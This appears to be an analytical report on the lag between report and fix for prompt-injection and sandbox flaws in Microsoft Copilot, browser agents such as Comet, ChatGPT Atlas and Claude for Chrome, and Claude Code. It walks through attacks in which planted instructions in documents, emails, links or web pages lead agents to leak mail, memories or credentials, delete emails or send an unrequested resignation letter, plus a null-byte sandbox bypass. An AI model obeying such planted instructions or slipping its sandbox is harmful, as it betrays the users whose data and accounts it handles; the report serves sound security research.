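In September or October 2025, Rehberger noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could display small web pages inside a chat. Microsoft had blocked ordinary images in these pages, but he found that the pages could still contact outside servers by loading a background image or a font. The Content Security Policy was even more permissive for fonts than for images. In the attack he demonstrated, a shared Word document made Copilot find an email and leak its text by including it in a font's URL.

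Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* gives a timeline of the 140 days. Microsoft took 27 days to confirm the flaw, was rolling out a fix 105 days later, and finished the rollout 8 days after that. If the preview feature launched when Rehberger first saw it, the launch-to-fix lag was between 140 and 185 days.

This was one of five reports he submitted within a few weeks. Others concerned Copilot's memory, which Microsoft had switched on by default. A document could plant an instruction in that memory that leaked any password the user pasted into later conversations. Microsoft reported this persistent attack fixed on 6 December 2025, 89 days before it closed the font channel. Until March, a malicious document could still steal data, but only in the conversation that used it.

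Rehberger also planted false memories in Copilot Personal, and Microsoft reported that flaw fixed on 6 December too. He then used a new browsing tool in Edge to leak a user's stored memories. Microsoft's staff could reproduce the attack at first but not later. Rehberger suspects that Microsoft had added filters in the meantime, but there is no date for this suspected fix.

### Links that run a prompt

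Varonis, a security company, found three leaks that began with a click on a genuine Microsoft link. A link to Copilot can contain a question so that the user doesn't have to type it. In Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), Copilot Personal treated the text in the link as if the user had typed it, so an attacker could put instructions there. A safeguard removed private data from the first web address Copilot opened, but not from later ones. The attacker's server could then keep sending Copilot instructions after the user had closed the chat.

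Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, dates the report of the Reprompt attack to 31 August 2025 and the fix to 13 January 2026, a lag of 135 days. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration* reports that Microsoft had confirmed the patch as of 14 January. Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) places the fix in Patch Tuesday, Microsoft's monthly release of updates. If part of the fix was an update to installed software, some users stayed exposed for longer. Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot.

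The business product had a similar flaw. In Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), a link to the product's search page made Copilot look through the user's mailbox and put what it found into an image address. Microsoft's safeguard neutralised images only after Copilot finished its answer, but the browser loaded them while the answer was still appearing. The Content Security Policy allowed Bing, whose image search would fetch an outside address, much as the Teams service had in EchoLeak.

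Microsoft assigned SearchLeak a CVE on 4 June 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reports that the patch came earlier in the month the article was published, but does not give the day. Varonis did not publish the date it reported the flaw to Microsoft, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fix took weeks or most of a year.

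CoSnitch also affected Copilot Personal. By then, links normally filled in a question without submitting it, but an undocumented setting still made Copilot run it automatically. Varonis found the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why automatic execution was impossible. An attacker could then read any Gmail or Google Drive account the user had connected and have Copilot send out the contents by opening a web address. A malicious web page could also plant instructions in Copilot's memory.

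In *CoSnitch* (2026), Varonis says that it reported the flaw in December 2025 and that Microsoft shipped patches on 18 August 2026. The lag of 230 to 260 days is the longest known in the series. In *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data*, Kantra (2026) calls the August patch the "final fix", which may mean that partial fixes came earlier, but neither account describes any.

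Microsoft already had the CoSnitch report when it fixed Reprompt in January. If the two flaws are variants of the same attack path, in which a link runs an attacker's prompt in Copilot Personal, then the January fix was only a first mitigation, and the complete fix came 352 days after the Reprompt report. Similarly, Microsoft fixed Rehberger's version of the memory flaw, which used an uploaded file, on 6 December 2025, but a web page may have been able to do the same for up to 255 more days.

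### What recurs and what is new

The newest case comes from the team that found EchoLeak. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes three ways an unopened email could leak data once the user made an ordinary request. One attack used code that Copilot ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment documented as blocking outgoing traffic. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

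| Flaw | Where the instruction came from | How the data left | What the user had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-character leak | Email or shared document | Link containing invisible text | Ask about the content, then click |
| EchoLeak | Email | Image fetched through Teams | Ask Copilot a question |
| Reprompt | Link to Copilot | Web address opened by Copilot | Click once |
| Copirate 365 | Shared document | Font or background image | Use Copilot with the document |
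| SearchLeak | Link to Copilot's search page | Image fetched through Bing | Click once |
| CoSnitch | Link to Copilot | Web address opened by Copilot | Click once |
| ReLeak | Email | Image, link to a saved file, or code | Ask Copilot a question |

Every case combined the three parts of Willison's trifecta, and the data always left in a request to an outside server. These requests were the part Microsoft could best control, but its fixes seem to have blocked one route at a time.

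The Content Security Policy is the clearest example. The allowlist that Ravia published for Microsoft 365 Copilot had nearly 30 entries, compared with four for Bing Chat in 2023. Any service on it that fetched outside addresses could pass data to an attacker. Bing, which SearchLeak used a year later, was on the list. Rehberger found that the lists differed between the apps that contain Copilot, and that individual employees seemed to have added addresses. He concluded that the lists were not a reliable barrier.

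OpenAI's public-index rule would probably have stopped several of these leaks. Rehberger does not think the Copilots use such a rule, and he recommends it.

Most of the new elements came with new features. HTML previews made the font channel possible, memory let an attack continue after a conversation ended, and connected accounts gave Copilot Personal access to Gmail. The timing flaw in SearchLeak and the use of Bing as a relay are types of web flaw that security teams have known about for over a decade. Varonis argues that prompt injection made them exploitable here because it let an attacker decide what appeared in Copilot's answer.

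### CVEs for hosted services

Microsoft fixed at least most of these flaws on its own servers, so those fixes had no adoption lag. It fixed all seven flaws before their finders published them, whereas Tenable published its ChatGPT bypass while that flaw was still open.

Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) acknowledges that cloud providers had generally not disclosed repaired flaws unless customers had to act. Its *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) describes notices to potentially affected customers that were "as targeted as possible". To disclose more of these fixes, Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would issue CVEs for hosted services, but it promises them only for critical flaws. Customers can filter out these entries.

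At least four of the seven cases have a CVE. According to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, the EchoLeak advisory was published only for transparency, as users had nothing to install. The advisory appeared on the same day as Aim's research, 11 to 41 days after the fix. The United Nations University (UNU) dates the CoSnitch patch and public CVE to the same day. Rehberger names no CVE for the hidden-character leak, and Varonis names none for Reprompt. The hidden-character leak was fixed around the time the policy began, and Reprompt may not have counted as critical.

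Severity ratings are a poor guide to how quickly Microsoft should have acted, because they were inconsistent. Microsoft first rated the hidden-character problem as low severity. It gave EchoLeak 9.3 on CVSS, a scale from 0 to 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft called SearchLeak critical, but SearchLeak's CVSS score was 6.5, and TechRadar reported the score as 10.

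For each of EchoLeak, Reprompt, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak, either Microsoft or the finders said they knew of no exploitation. This is some evidence that the harm was small, especially when it comes from Microsoft, which runs the service and holds its logs. But such attacks are hard to spot. Varonis writes that the request that carried data out in CoSnitch looked like a request for any other page Copilot opens. Customers are less able to check than Microsoft is, because changes to Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory left no entries in the audit log, according to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026.

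### Whether the fixes are getting faster

The lag between report and fix is known for five cases. In order of report date, the lags are 120 to 167 days, 90 to 150, 135, 140, and 230 to 260. The last three rise, which rules out a steady improvement. All five are longer than the 23 to 68 days Microsoft took to fix the simpler image leak in Bing Chat in 2023.

The dates also do not establish that Microsoft is getting slower. If the lag was, say, 125 days for the hidden-character leak and 130 for EchoLeak, each of the five lags would be longer than the one before. But lags of 160 and 100 days fit the record equally well, and then the second would be much shorter than the first. For Microsoft 365 Copilot alone, the three known lags could rank in almost any order by length.

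Exact dates would help, but five or six lags can reveal only a very regular trend. Five different lags can occur in 5! = 120 orders. If all orders were equally likely, the probability of an unbroken rise or fall would be 2/120, or 1.7%. Allowing one pair to be out of order raises the probability to 10/120, or 8.3%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With six lags, a trend could meet that threshold with at most one of the 15 pairs out of order.

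Even this calculation is too generous, because it assumes the cases are independent. Microsoft was working on Reprompt, Copirate 365 and CoSnitch at the same time in December 2025 and early January 2026, so one overloaded team could have delayed all three. The flaws also differed in difficulty and affected two products. The series includes a flaw reported in mid-2026 only if Microsoft has already fixed it, which biases the newest cases towards short lags.

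The missing report dates could change how the lags compare. For example, if Cato reported the first ReLeak route in August 2026, Microsoft fixed it in under seven weeks, and the last lag in the series would be the shortest instead of the longest.

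## Browser agents: Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome

A browser agent reads web pages and operates them for the user by clicking links, filling in forms and sending messages. It works in the user's own browser, where the user is usually already logged in to email, shops and perhaps a bank. In July 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released Comet, a browser built around an agent. In August, Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers a Chrome extension, Claude for Chrome, and published how often attacks on it succeeded. In October, OpenAI released the ChatGPT Atlas browser to all Mac users, but offered its agent only to paying users, as a preview.

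### How an agent gets around the separation of websites

Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops scripts from one origin (the combination of a page's protocol, domain and port) from reading pages from another. A malicious site in one tab therefore can't read the user's mailbox in another tab, even though the user is logged in to it.

The same-origin policy does not stop an agent that moves between sites as the user would. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes how these products keep an interaction history of the user's instructions and the agent's observations and responses, which the model uses to choose its next action. Suppose a shopping page contains a planted instruction to look something up in the user's mailbox. The instruction enters the history, the agent opens the mailbox with the user's login, and the mailbox's contents enter the history too. The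 agent can then type them into a form on a third site. The browser doesn't block this because no script has read another site's page.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven such browsers and found that their makers differed widely in what they let the agent read and do. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. But a strict version would also stop an agent from copying flight details from an email into a hotel booking, which is the kind of task people want it for. The University of Washington, where Roesner and Kohlbrenner work, reports that there is no clear way yet to solve the problem and keep the capabilities. The least risky browser they tested, Firefox AI Mode, was also the most limited.

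Most cases with usable dates involve specific attacks, because dates are rarely available for weaknesses in the design of a whole product. Perplexity and OpenAI declined the Washington researchers' report, and Anthropic did not respond. Trail of Bits did not name the products it attacked, because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure.

### Comet and two fixes that fell short

Perplexity launched Comet in July 2025, according to the references in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on securing browser agents. That same month, the security team at Brave, which makes a competing browser, examined Comet while building its own agent.

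Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, trace the flaw to how Comet summarised pages, passing the page's text to the model without separating it from the user's request. In their demonstration, a Reddit comment contained hidden instructions. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent looked up the user's email address, requested a login code for their Perplexity account, read the code in Gmail and posted both as a reply to the comment, which allowed the attacker to take over the account. A web address check like ChatGPT's would probably not have prevented this, because the data left in a post on the site the user was already visiting.

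| Event | Date in 2025 | Days since report |
|---|---|---|
| Brave finds and reports the flaw | 25 July | 0 |
| Perplexity makes a first fix | 27 July | 2 |
| Brave retests and finds the fix incomplete | 28 July | 3 |
| Brave announces that it will publish | 11 August | 17 |
| Brave retests and the flaw appears patched | 13 August | 19 |
| Brave publishes | 20 August | 26 |
| Brave finds that the attack still partly works | 20 August or later | 26 or more |

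Perplexity's quick first change may not count as a first mitigation, because Brave does not specify whether it stopped the original demonstration. If it did not, the first mitigation came 3 to 19 days after the report. The launch-to-fix lag is 2 to 26 days for the first change and 19 to 43 days for the apparent patch, depending on which day in July Comet launched. Brave reported the remaining problem to Perplexity again, and the complete fix has no date, so the case is censored with a minimum lag of 26 days.

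Brave's retests showed that the apparent fixes after 2 days and 19 days were both incomplete. Few people who find vulnerabilities publish retests, so some of the short lags recorded in other cases may also be underestimates.

Researchers kept finding flaws in Comet. Brave published more attacks on AI browsers in October 2025, and Willison noted that it was unclear whether the vendors had mitigated them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, placed Comet at the highest level of autonomy in its sample because it doesn't ask for approval once the user has started a task. The survey found no Comet-specific safety evaluations and no third-party testing, so outsiders can't tell from Perplexity's publications whether attacks on Comet have become less likely to succeed.

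### ChatGPT Atlas and continuous hardening

OpenAI released Atlas on 21 October 2025, according to TelecomTalk. Free users could install the browser, but only Plus, Pro and Business subscribers could use agent mode. OpenAI had been able to learn from Comet, and Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that it adopted several of Brave's security recommendations for the release.

Fortune (2025) describes the safeguards that OpenAI's security chief listed when Atlas launched. In logged-out mode, the agent works without the user's account credentials, so a planted instruction can't make it open the user's mailbox. This protection is strong, but the user has to choose it, and it rules out any task that needs an account. Watch Mode helps users follow what the agent does on sensitive sites. OpenAI had also built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly.

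Within two days of the launch, users were posting successful attacks. One used hidden "copy to clipboard" actions in a web page's buttons. Tech Digest mentions others that hid instructions in documents such as Google Docs. None of these attacks has a known report date, so their report-to-fix lag is unknown.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described how the company looks for such attacks itself. Its method is a loop:

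1. A language model that plays the attacker writes a planted instruction, for example in an email.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker model revises the instruction and tries again, several times, before it settles on a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, makes the attacker model better at finding instructions that work.
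5. OpenAI trains the browser agent to ignore the successful attacks and releases the new version. It also uses the records of the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

The attacker model has an advantage over real attackers because it can read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users. It found attacks that took tens or even hundreds of steps, and some strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. In one example, a planted email made the agent send the user's boss a resignation letter instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for.

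OpenAI had already given the retrained agent to all Atlas users by 22 December, so this fix came at most 62 days after launch. The report-to-fix lag is unknown, because no outsider reported the attack and OpenAI did not publish the date its attacker model found it. A company that finds its own flaws can fix them before anyone else knows, which is good for users, but then only the company's own records show how long the fix took.

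The update's effect is also hard to judge, because OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the retraining, and an agent trained against one attacker may still fall for another. The company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams. By this account, the loop can produce a series of mitigations with known dates, but is unlikely to produce a complete fix.

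In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026, 292 days after launch, and moved its functions to the ChatGPT desktop app, the coding product Codex and a Chrome extension. Retiring Atlas ends users' exposure through that browser but doesn't fix its flaws. If the new products share a flaw with Atlas, their users are still exposed, and only a new test can show whether the flaw is there.

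### Claude for Chrome's widening release

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced the trial on 26 August 2025 for 1,000 users of Max, the company's most expensive individual plan. Anthropic wrote that it still had vulnerabilities to fix before a general release. Users could choose which sites Claude could access, and Claude asked for confirmation before risky actions such as purchases. Anthropic also blocked Claude from some categories of site, including financial services, and had begun testing classifiers that look for suspicious instructions.

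Before the trial, Anthropic ran 123 test cases, covering 29 attack scenarios, in an experimental autonomous mode where Claude asks for confirmation less often. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email that claimed to come from the user's employer got Claude to delete the user's emails.

The safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to 0% on a separate set of four attack types that used browser-specific tricks, such as form fields that people can't see. Anthropic did not give the number of attempts, but a rate of 35.7% requires at least 14 (five successes). If there were only 14 independent attempts, the true success rate with safeguards could still be as high as 19%, at the 95% confidence level.

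In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max users and published results from a new test. This time an automated attacker got 100 attempts in each environment and could adapt to what had worked. Attacks succeeded 7.6% to 11.1% of the time with the original safeguards, depending on the model, and 1.4% to 2.4% of the time with improved ones. By July 2026, every paying subscriber could use the extension in beta. It left beta in late August under the slightly different name Claude in Chrome, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026), published on August 27.

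### How to date a fix by its success rate

An attack's success rate can fall for years without reaching zero, so this kind of flaw has no obvious fix date. One solution is to set a threshold and date the fix to the first public version that meets it. The threshold has to specify a percentage, a test and the number of attempts the attacker gets. Every model that users can select should meet it, because an attacker needs only one weak model. Companies publish such figures only occasionally, so the fix date will be a range from the last measurement above the threshold to the first one at or below it.

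A reasonable threshold for a first mitigation is a 1% attack success rate in autonomous mode, against an attacker who adapts. If each of the 1,000 pilot users had met one attack in that mode, a rate of 11.2% would have meant about 112 successful attacks, and 1% would have meant 10. Ten is still too many to call the flaw fixed, and Anthropic itself wrote that 1% "still represents meaningful risk". Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such a product could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. No test can establish a rate of zero, so Claude for Chrome would have no fix date by that standard.

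A 1% threshold also needs a fairly large test, because it takes 299 independent attempts with no successes to be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%. The pilot's 123 cases, run once each, were too few, since even with no successes the true rate might have been 2.4%. Anthropic's November test had roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each combination of model and safeguards, which is enough if the attempts were reasonably independent.

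The table applies three thresholds to the figures Anthropic published at each stage.

| Threshold | Last measurement above it | First measurement at or below it | Lag from the pilot's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | None after launch | 11.2%, at launch | 0 days |
| 10% | 11.2%, at launch | 1.4% to 2.4%, November 2025 | Up to 96 days |
| 1% | 1.4% to 2.4%, November 2025 | 0% to 0.3%, August 2026 | 67 to 366 days |

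The pilot passed a 15% threshold on its first day, but under a 10% threshold the same product had an open flaw for up to three months. A company that chooses its threshold after seeing its results can therefore choose its measured lag.

The choice of test matters just as much. By August 2026, no attack in Anthropic's original test succeeded against its newest models, so the company retired that test and replaced it with stronger attacks from professional attackers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that on the new test, attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025, about twelve times the 1.4% that the November test gave for the same model. The two tests differ in several ways, including how Anthropic graded the results, but the gap is too large to ignore. On the new test, the November version fails all three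 thresholds, and each gives a lag of 67 to 366 days.

The newer safeguards did much better on the stronger test. With them, no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5. An even stronger test could raise these figures too, so any fix date based on a threshold is provisional.

### Flaws that do not depend on the model

These success rates measure how well Claude resists planted instructions. They don't cover attacks that use the extension's own code to start a task. An early flaw of this kind, ShadowPrompt, let a malicious website insert prompts into the extension. According to BeyondMachines, the flaw affected every version before 1.0.41, which Anthropic released on 15 January 2026. If the pilot version was also affected, the lag from launch to fix was 142 days.

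Anthropic's fix was to accept messages only from the main claude.ai domain. But other extensions can run scripts on that domain. In late April 2026, the browser security company LayerX showed that another extension could use this access to give Claude any instruction, a flaw it called ClaudeBleed. In May, Anthropic limited such requests to nine fixed tasks.

Manifold Security then found that another extension could still start these tasks, because Claude's extension did not check whether a click came from a person or a script. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. By default the user still had to approve the task, but in the "Act without asking" mode it ran immediately. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the second.

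The Hacker News (2026) reports that Manifold told Anthropic about the flaw on 21 May and that Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which "remains open pending a complete fix". It marked that internal report resolved before 9 June, but the code had not changed by version 1.0.80 on 7 July. There was no patch, CVE or advisory as of 14 July, so the lag is at least 54 days. Nobody appears to have announced a fix since, so it is unknown whether the flaw is still open in December 2026.

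This evidence is unusually good, because anyone can inspect an extension's code. The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80 and confirmed the flaw itself.

Manifold's researcher argued that the fix needed only one line of code, according to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*. One line would probably have been enough for a first mitigation, but a complete fix is harder because the extension would have to stop treating everything on claude.ai as coming from the user. Later research suggests this problem extends beyond Chrome. In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed that an extension in control of claude.ai could make the Claude desktop app run code, even on another computer signed in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, the feature Weizman used, but he writes that other Claude features have the same design.

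If the forged click still works, the general release in August may have made it more dangerous. By default, Claude now approves actions that a classifier labels as safe and consistent with the user's request. A forged click makes the attacker's task look like the user's request, so the classifier might approve actions that a person would have questioned.

### The same attacks on all three products

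LayerX also tried one attack on all three products and three smaller ones. A web page gave the agents a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, which led them to treat what followed as a game. They then copied login credentials from the user's private code repository and sent them to the attacker. LayerX published the dates of its reports. On 24 June 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) described the vendors' responses. The lags below assume these responses were still current that day.

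| Product | Report | Response | Report-to-fix lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed without action | At least 247 days |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed, date missing | At most 237 days |
| Claude for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Attempted fix failed | At least 149 days |

OpenAI was the only one of the three companies to fix this flaw, although Anthropic had launched most cautiously and published the most about its testing. One attack isn't enough evidence to rank the companies, but it suggests that a staged launch mainly limits how many people are exposed to an unfixed flaw and may do little to shorten the lag.

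In August 2026, four days before Atlas's retirement, the security company Zenity demonstrated another attack that worked on all three products, as well as on Google's and Microsoft's. According to Callahan, the user only had to visit a compromised page, and some vendors declined to patch.

A month later, Forever Security, where Weizman works, described how a malicious extension could take over the agents in Comet, Claude in Chrome and two other products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that Comet was the worst affected, because the attacker could also read files on the user's computer. Forever Security received $7,000 for the Comet finding and $600 for the Claude one. Microsoft issued a CVE for the related flaw in Edge and fixed it on 2 July. The Comet and Claude findings have no CVE, so the public evidence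 for them is Forever Security's own account.

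## Claude Code: frequent fixes and few notices

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits files and runs shell commands on a developer's own computer. Anthropic's *Release Notes* date its research preview to 24 February 2025 and its general release to 22 May. Unlike ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, it is an installed product, so its fixes have an adoption lag.

Two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox show that flaws can stay open for a long time even when a vendor responds quickly to reports. Anthropic fixed the first within eight days of the first report. It fixed the second three days before an outside report arrived, but by then the flaw had been open for more than five months.

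### Permission rules and the sandbox

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic exempted some commands it considered harmless, such as one that only prints text. Users can add allow rules, which let Claude run matching commands without asking, and deny rules, which block matching commands. Asking works only if people read the requests. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of them, and paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

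The sandbox uses the operating system to confine the commands that Claude runs, regardless of the model's output. By default, these commands can write only inside the project folder, although they can read most of the computer. Their network traffic must pass through a proxy, a separate program that checks each destination against a list of approved domains. With these limits in place, Claude can run most commands without a permission request, and the number of requests fell by 84%.

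Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why the sandbox needs both network and file limits. Without the network limits, a manipulated agent could send out the keys to a user's servers. Without the file limits, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

The sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, according to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026. The two flaws therefore affected only people who had turned it on. Anthropic's documentation from November 2025 had told these users that even a successful prompt injection could not send data to an attacker's server.

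### Two holes in the network sandbox

The first flaw affected users who wanted the strictest setting. An empty list of approved domains should have blocked all network traffic. But sandbox-runtime, the open-source library behind the sandbox, restricted the network only if the list had at least one entry, so an empty list left traffic unrestricted.

The second flaw affected lists with wildcards, which approve every domain name with a certain ending. The proxy compared the end of the requested name with the list, while the operating system stopped reading the name at a null byte, a character that marks the end of a text. An attacker could therefore write a name that passed the check but led to a different server. Neither flaw seems to have affected users who had listed only exact domain names.

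To exploit either flaw, an attacker first had to get a command running inside the sandbox, for example by prompt injection. Aonan Guan, the researcher who reported both flaws to Anthropic, had already shown that an attacker could hijack a related tool, Claude Code Security Review, through GitHub comments.

| | Empty list | Null byte |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of the sandbox | 20 October 2025 | 20 October 2025 |
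| First outside report | 18 November 2025 on GitHub, 21 November from Guan | 3 April 2026 |
| Fix in the library | 24 November 2025 | 27 March 2026 |
| Fix in Claude Code | 26 November 2025 | 31 March 2026, or 1 April |
| Launch-to-fix lag | 37 days | 162 or 163 days |
| Report-to-fix lag | 5 to 8 days | −3 or −2 days |
| First public notice | 4 December 2025, for the library only | 20 May 2026, from Guan |
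| Notice lag | 8 days | 49 or 50 days |

The launch date comes from Guan, who describes the sandbox as generally available from 20 October. Anthropic's announcement called the underlying library a research preview. One copy of that announcement is dated 8 October, but it has placeholders where links should be, so it is probably a draft. A Japanese translation, Anthropic's *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), dates the original to 20 October. Counting from 8 October would add 12 days to both launch-to-fix lags.

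Anthropic and Guan also disagree about which version contained the second fix. Anthropic says it was 2.1.88, released on 31 March, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. Guan says it was 2.1.90. Anthropic's *Changelog*, the public list of changes in each version, has no entry for 2.1.88, and its entries for the next two versions don't mention the flaw. The missing entry is only weak evidence against Anthropic's account. Version 2.1.100 has no entry either, but a later entry attributes a bug to it, which suggests it was released. The disagreement makes little difference, because even 2.1.90, which the changelog dates to 1 April, came out two days before Guan's report.

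A negative report-to-fix lag doesn't measure how fast Anthropic reacted. The public accounts don't include the date Anthropic itself discovered the flaw, so the company may have fixed it within a day or known about it for months. Either way, users were exposed for 162 days. Including the −3 days in an average would make Anthropic look faster at handling reports, even though no report prompted this fix.

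### The dispute over notice

The first flaw received a CVE number for the library but not for Claude Code. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) credits the developer who had raised the problem on GitHub. OpenCVE's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* (2025) lists the number as reserved on 2 December, two days before publication. Anthropic's release note for the fixed version of Claude Code mentioned a change in how the proxy looks up addresses, but no security flaw.

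Guan asked for a separate CVE for Claude Code. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused because the root cause was in the library. This reasoning has some merit, since a second number would make one flaw look like two. But Guan points out that most Claude Code users have never heard of the library, so they would not recognise a warning about it. An advisory for Claude Code that cited the library's CVE would have met both concerns.

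The low severity score made the record even easier to miss. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the vulnerability as 1.8 out of 10. The score is based on the assumptions that the attacker already has local access and high privileges, and that little confidential data is at risk. Those assumptions would suit many ordinary programs better than a sandbox, which is meant to contain untrusted commands already running on the machine. This sandbox was supposed to keep such commands from sending out private files.

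Anthropic issued neither a CVE nor an advisory for the second flaw. It closed Guan's report as a duplicate of an internal finding, and a spokesperson told Lyons that anyone could view the fix in the library's public code. Guan accepts Anthropic's timeline and acknowledges that some vendors do not issue CVEs for such flaws, but he considers an advisory essential because without one, users never learn that they were at risk.

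Guan has the better case. A code change is not a public notice if users have to work out that it repairs a security flaw. Anthropic's silence after the release mainly kept the information from users, who might have checked their logs or replaced exposed passwords. Vendors often keep quiet so that attackers do not learn of a flaw before users have updated, but this repair had been public since 27 March, four days before Anthropic released the fixed product, and attackers could have read it there.

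Guan also argues that a sandbox with a hole is worse than none, because its users believe they are protected. This is partly convincing, since people who turned the sandbox on also gave up most of the permission requests that might have alerted them. But the limits on writing files still applied, and the network limits failed only with certain settings. Neither SecurityWeek nor Lyons reports an actual theft.

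### More than thirty fixes in two months

These two flaws became public because outsiders wrote about them. To find others, the security company Backslash reviewed every release of Claude Code from April to early June 2026. Its staff picked out the security fixes, matched each to a version and date, and reproduced some of the flaws on older versions (Pik, 2026, *Auto-Update or Inherit the Risk*). They found more than thirty flaws. Pik, Backslash's co-founder, ranks eight as the most concerning. The table lists five of those and one other that Pik describes alongside them.

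| Version | Date in 2026 | What the flaw allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.98 | 9 April | Commands wrongly classed as read-only could run any code |
| 2.1.113 | 17 April | A rule that allowed file searches also allowed deleting files and running other programs |
| 2.1.153 | 28 May | A user's Anthropic login token could end up with their employer's own gateway |
| 2.1.154 | 28 May | One malformed entry cancelled a company's whole policy on outside tools |
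| 2.1.160 | 2 June | Claude could change files that run automatically when a terminal opens, without asking |
| 2.1.162 | 3 June | Search tools could show Claude files that the user had barred it from reading |

Backslash sells a product that records which version of Claude Code is on each of a company's computers, so it benefits if old versions look dangerous. Its facts mostly match the changelog, which includes all six flaws Backslash lists for versions 2.1.98 and 2.1.113, with the same dates. Pik makes one error, placing these releases two months apart when the gap was eight days.

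The total depends on judgement, because the changelog labels only some of the security fixes. Pik counts eleven in version 2.1.98. About nine of those clearly repair a check that was too lax, and the rest are borderline. In version 2.1.113, Anthropic labelled three lines "Security" but listed a fourth security fix among the ordinary bug fixes. That fix stopped commands from running outside the sandbox without a request.

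Thirty is also a minimum because a review of the changelog misses any fix that Anthropic left out of it, such as the one for the null-byte flaw.

Pik adds that Anthropic patches fast and documents "more than anyone". The claim about documentation is plausible, but Pik offers no count for other vendors. The review can't establish that Anthropic patches fast, because a changelog line dates only the fix. For some ordinary bugs, the changelog names the version that introduced the problem, but for the security fixes in 2.1.98 and 2.1.113 it gives neither that version nor the date Anthropic learned of the problem. The launch-to-fix and report-to-fix lags are therefore both unknown.

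The review shows that Anthropic releases fixes often. Pik counted about 30 updates in May. In the first half of June, Anthropic released 16 versions of Claude Code and OpenAI released 6 of its competing Codex, according to CyberScoop's *AI’s constant patching treadmill can be a security problem*. AR's *Claude Code Release Pulse* (2026) counted 385 versions of Claude Code between 2 April 2025 and 3 September 2026, or about five a week.

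Anthropic continued to mix security changes with other news into the autumn. It lists seven dated releases between 30 October and 10 November 2026, and the same list includes a recommendation for two typefaces. On 9 November, Anthropic extended its safety checks to two file commands when Claude calls them by their full path, such as /bin/cp. Readers have to infer that Claude Code had not previously checked those commands in the same way.

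### Why so many flaws keep appearing

Pik traces the flaws to the layer that decides which actions need approval. That layer has to predict what the operating system will do with a line of text, and every feature Anthropic adds gives it more to predict. The file-search rule is a simple example, because the standard search command can also delete the files it finds or start another program.

Anthropic gives a compatible explanation, which is that the parts a company builds itself are usually the weakest. It has found that the isolation tools it adopted from elsewhere are dependable, and it drew the same lesson from a failure in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Both sandbox flaws fit this pattern because they were in Anthropic's own filtering code rather than the operating system's controls.

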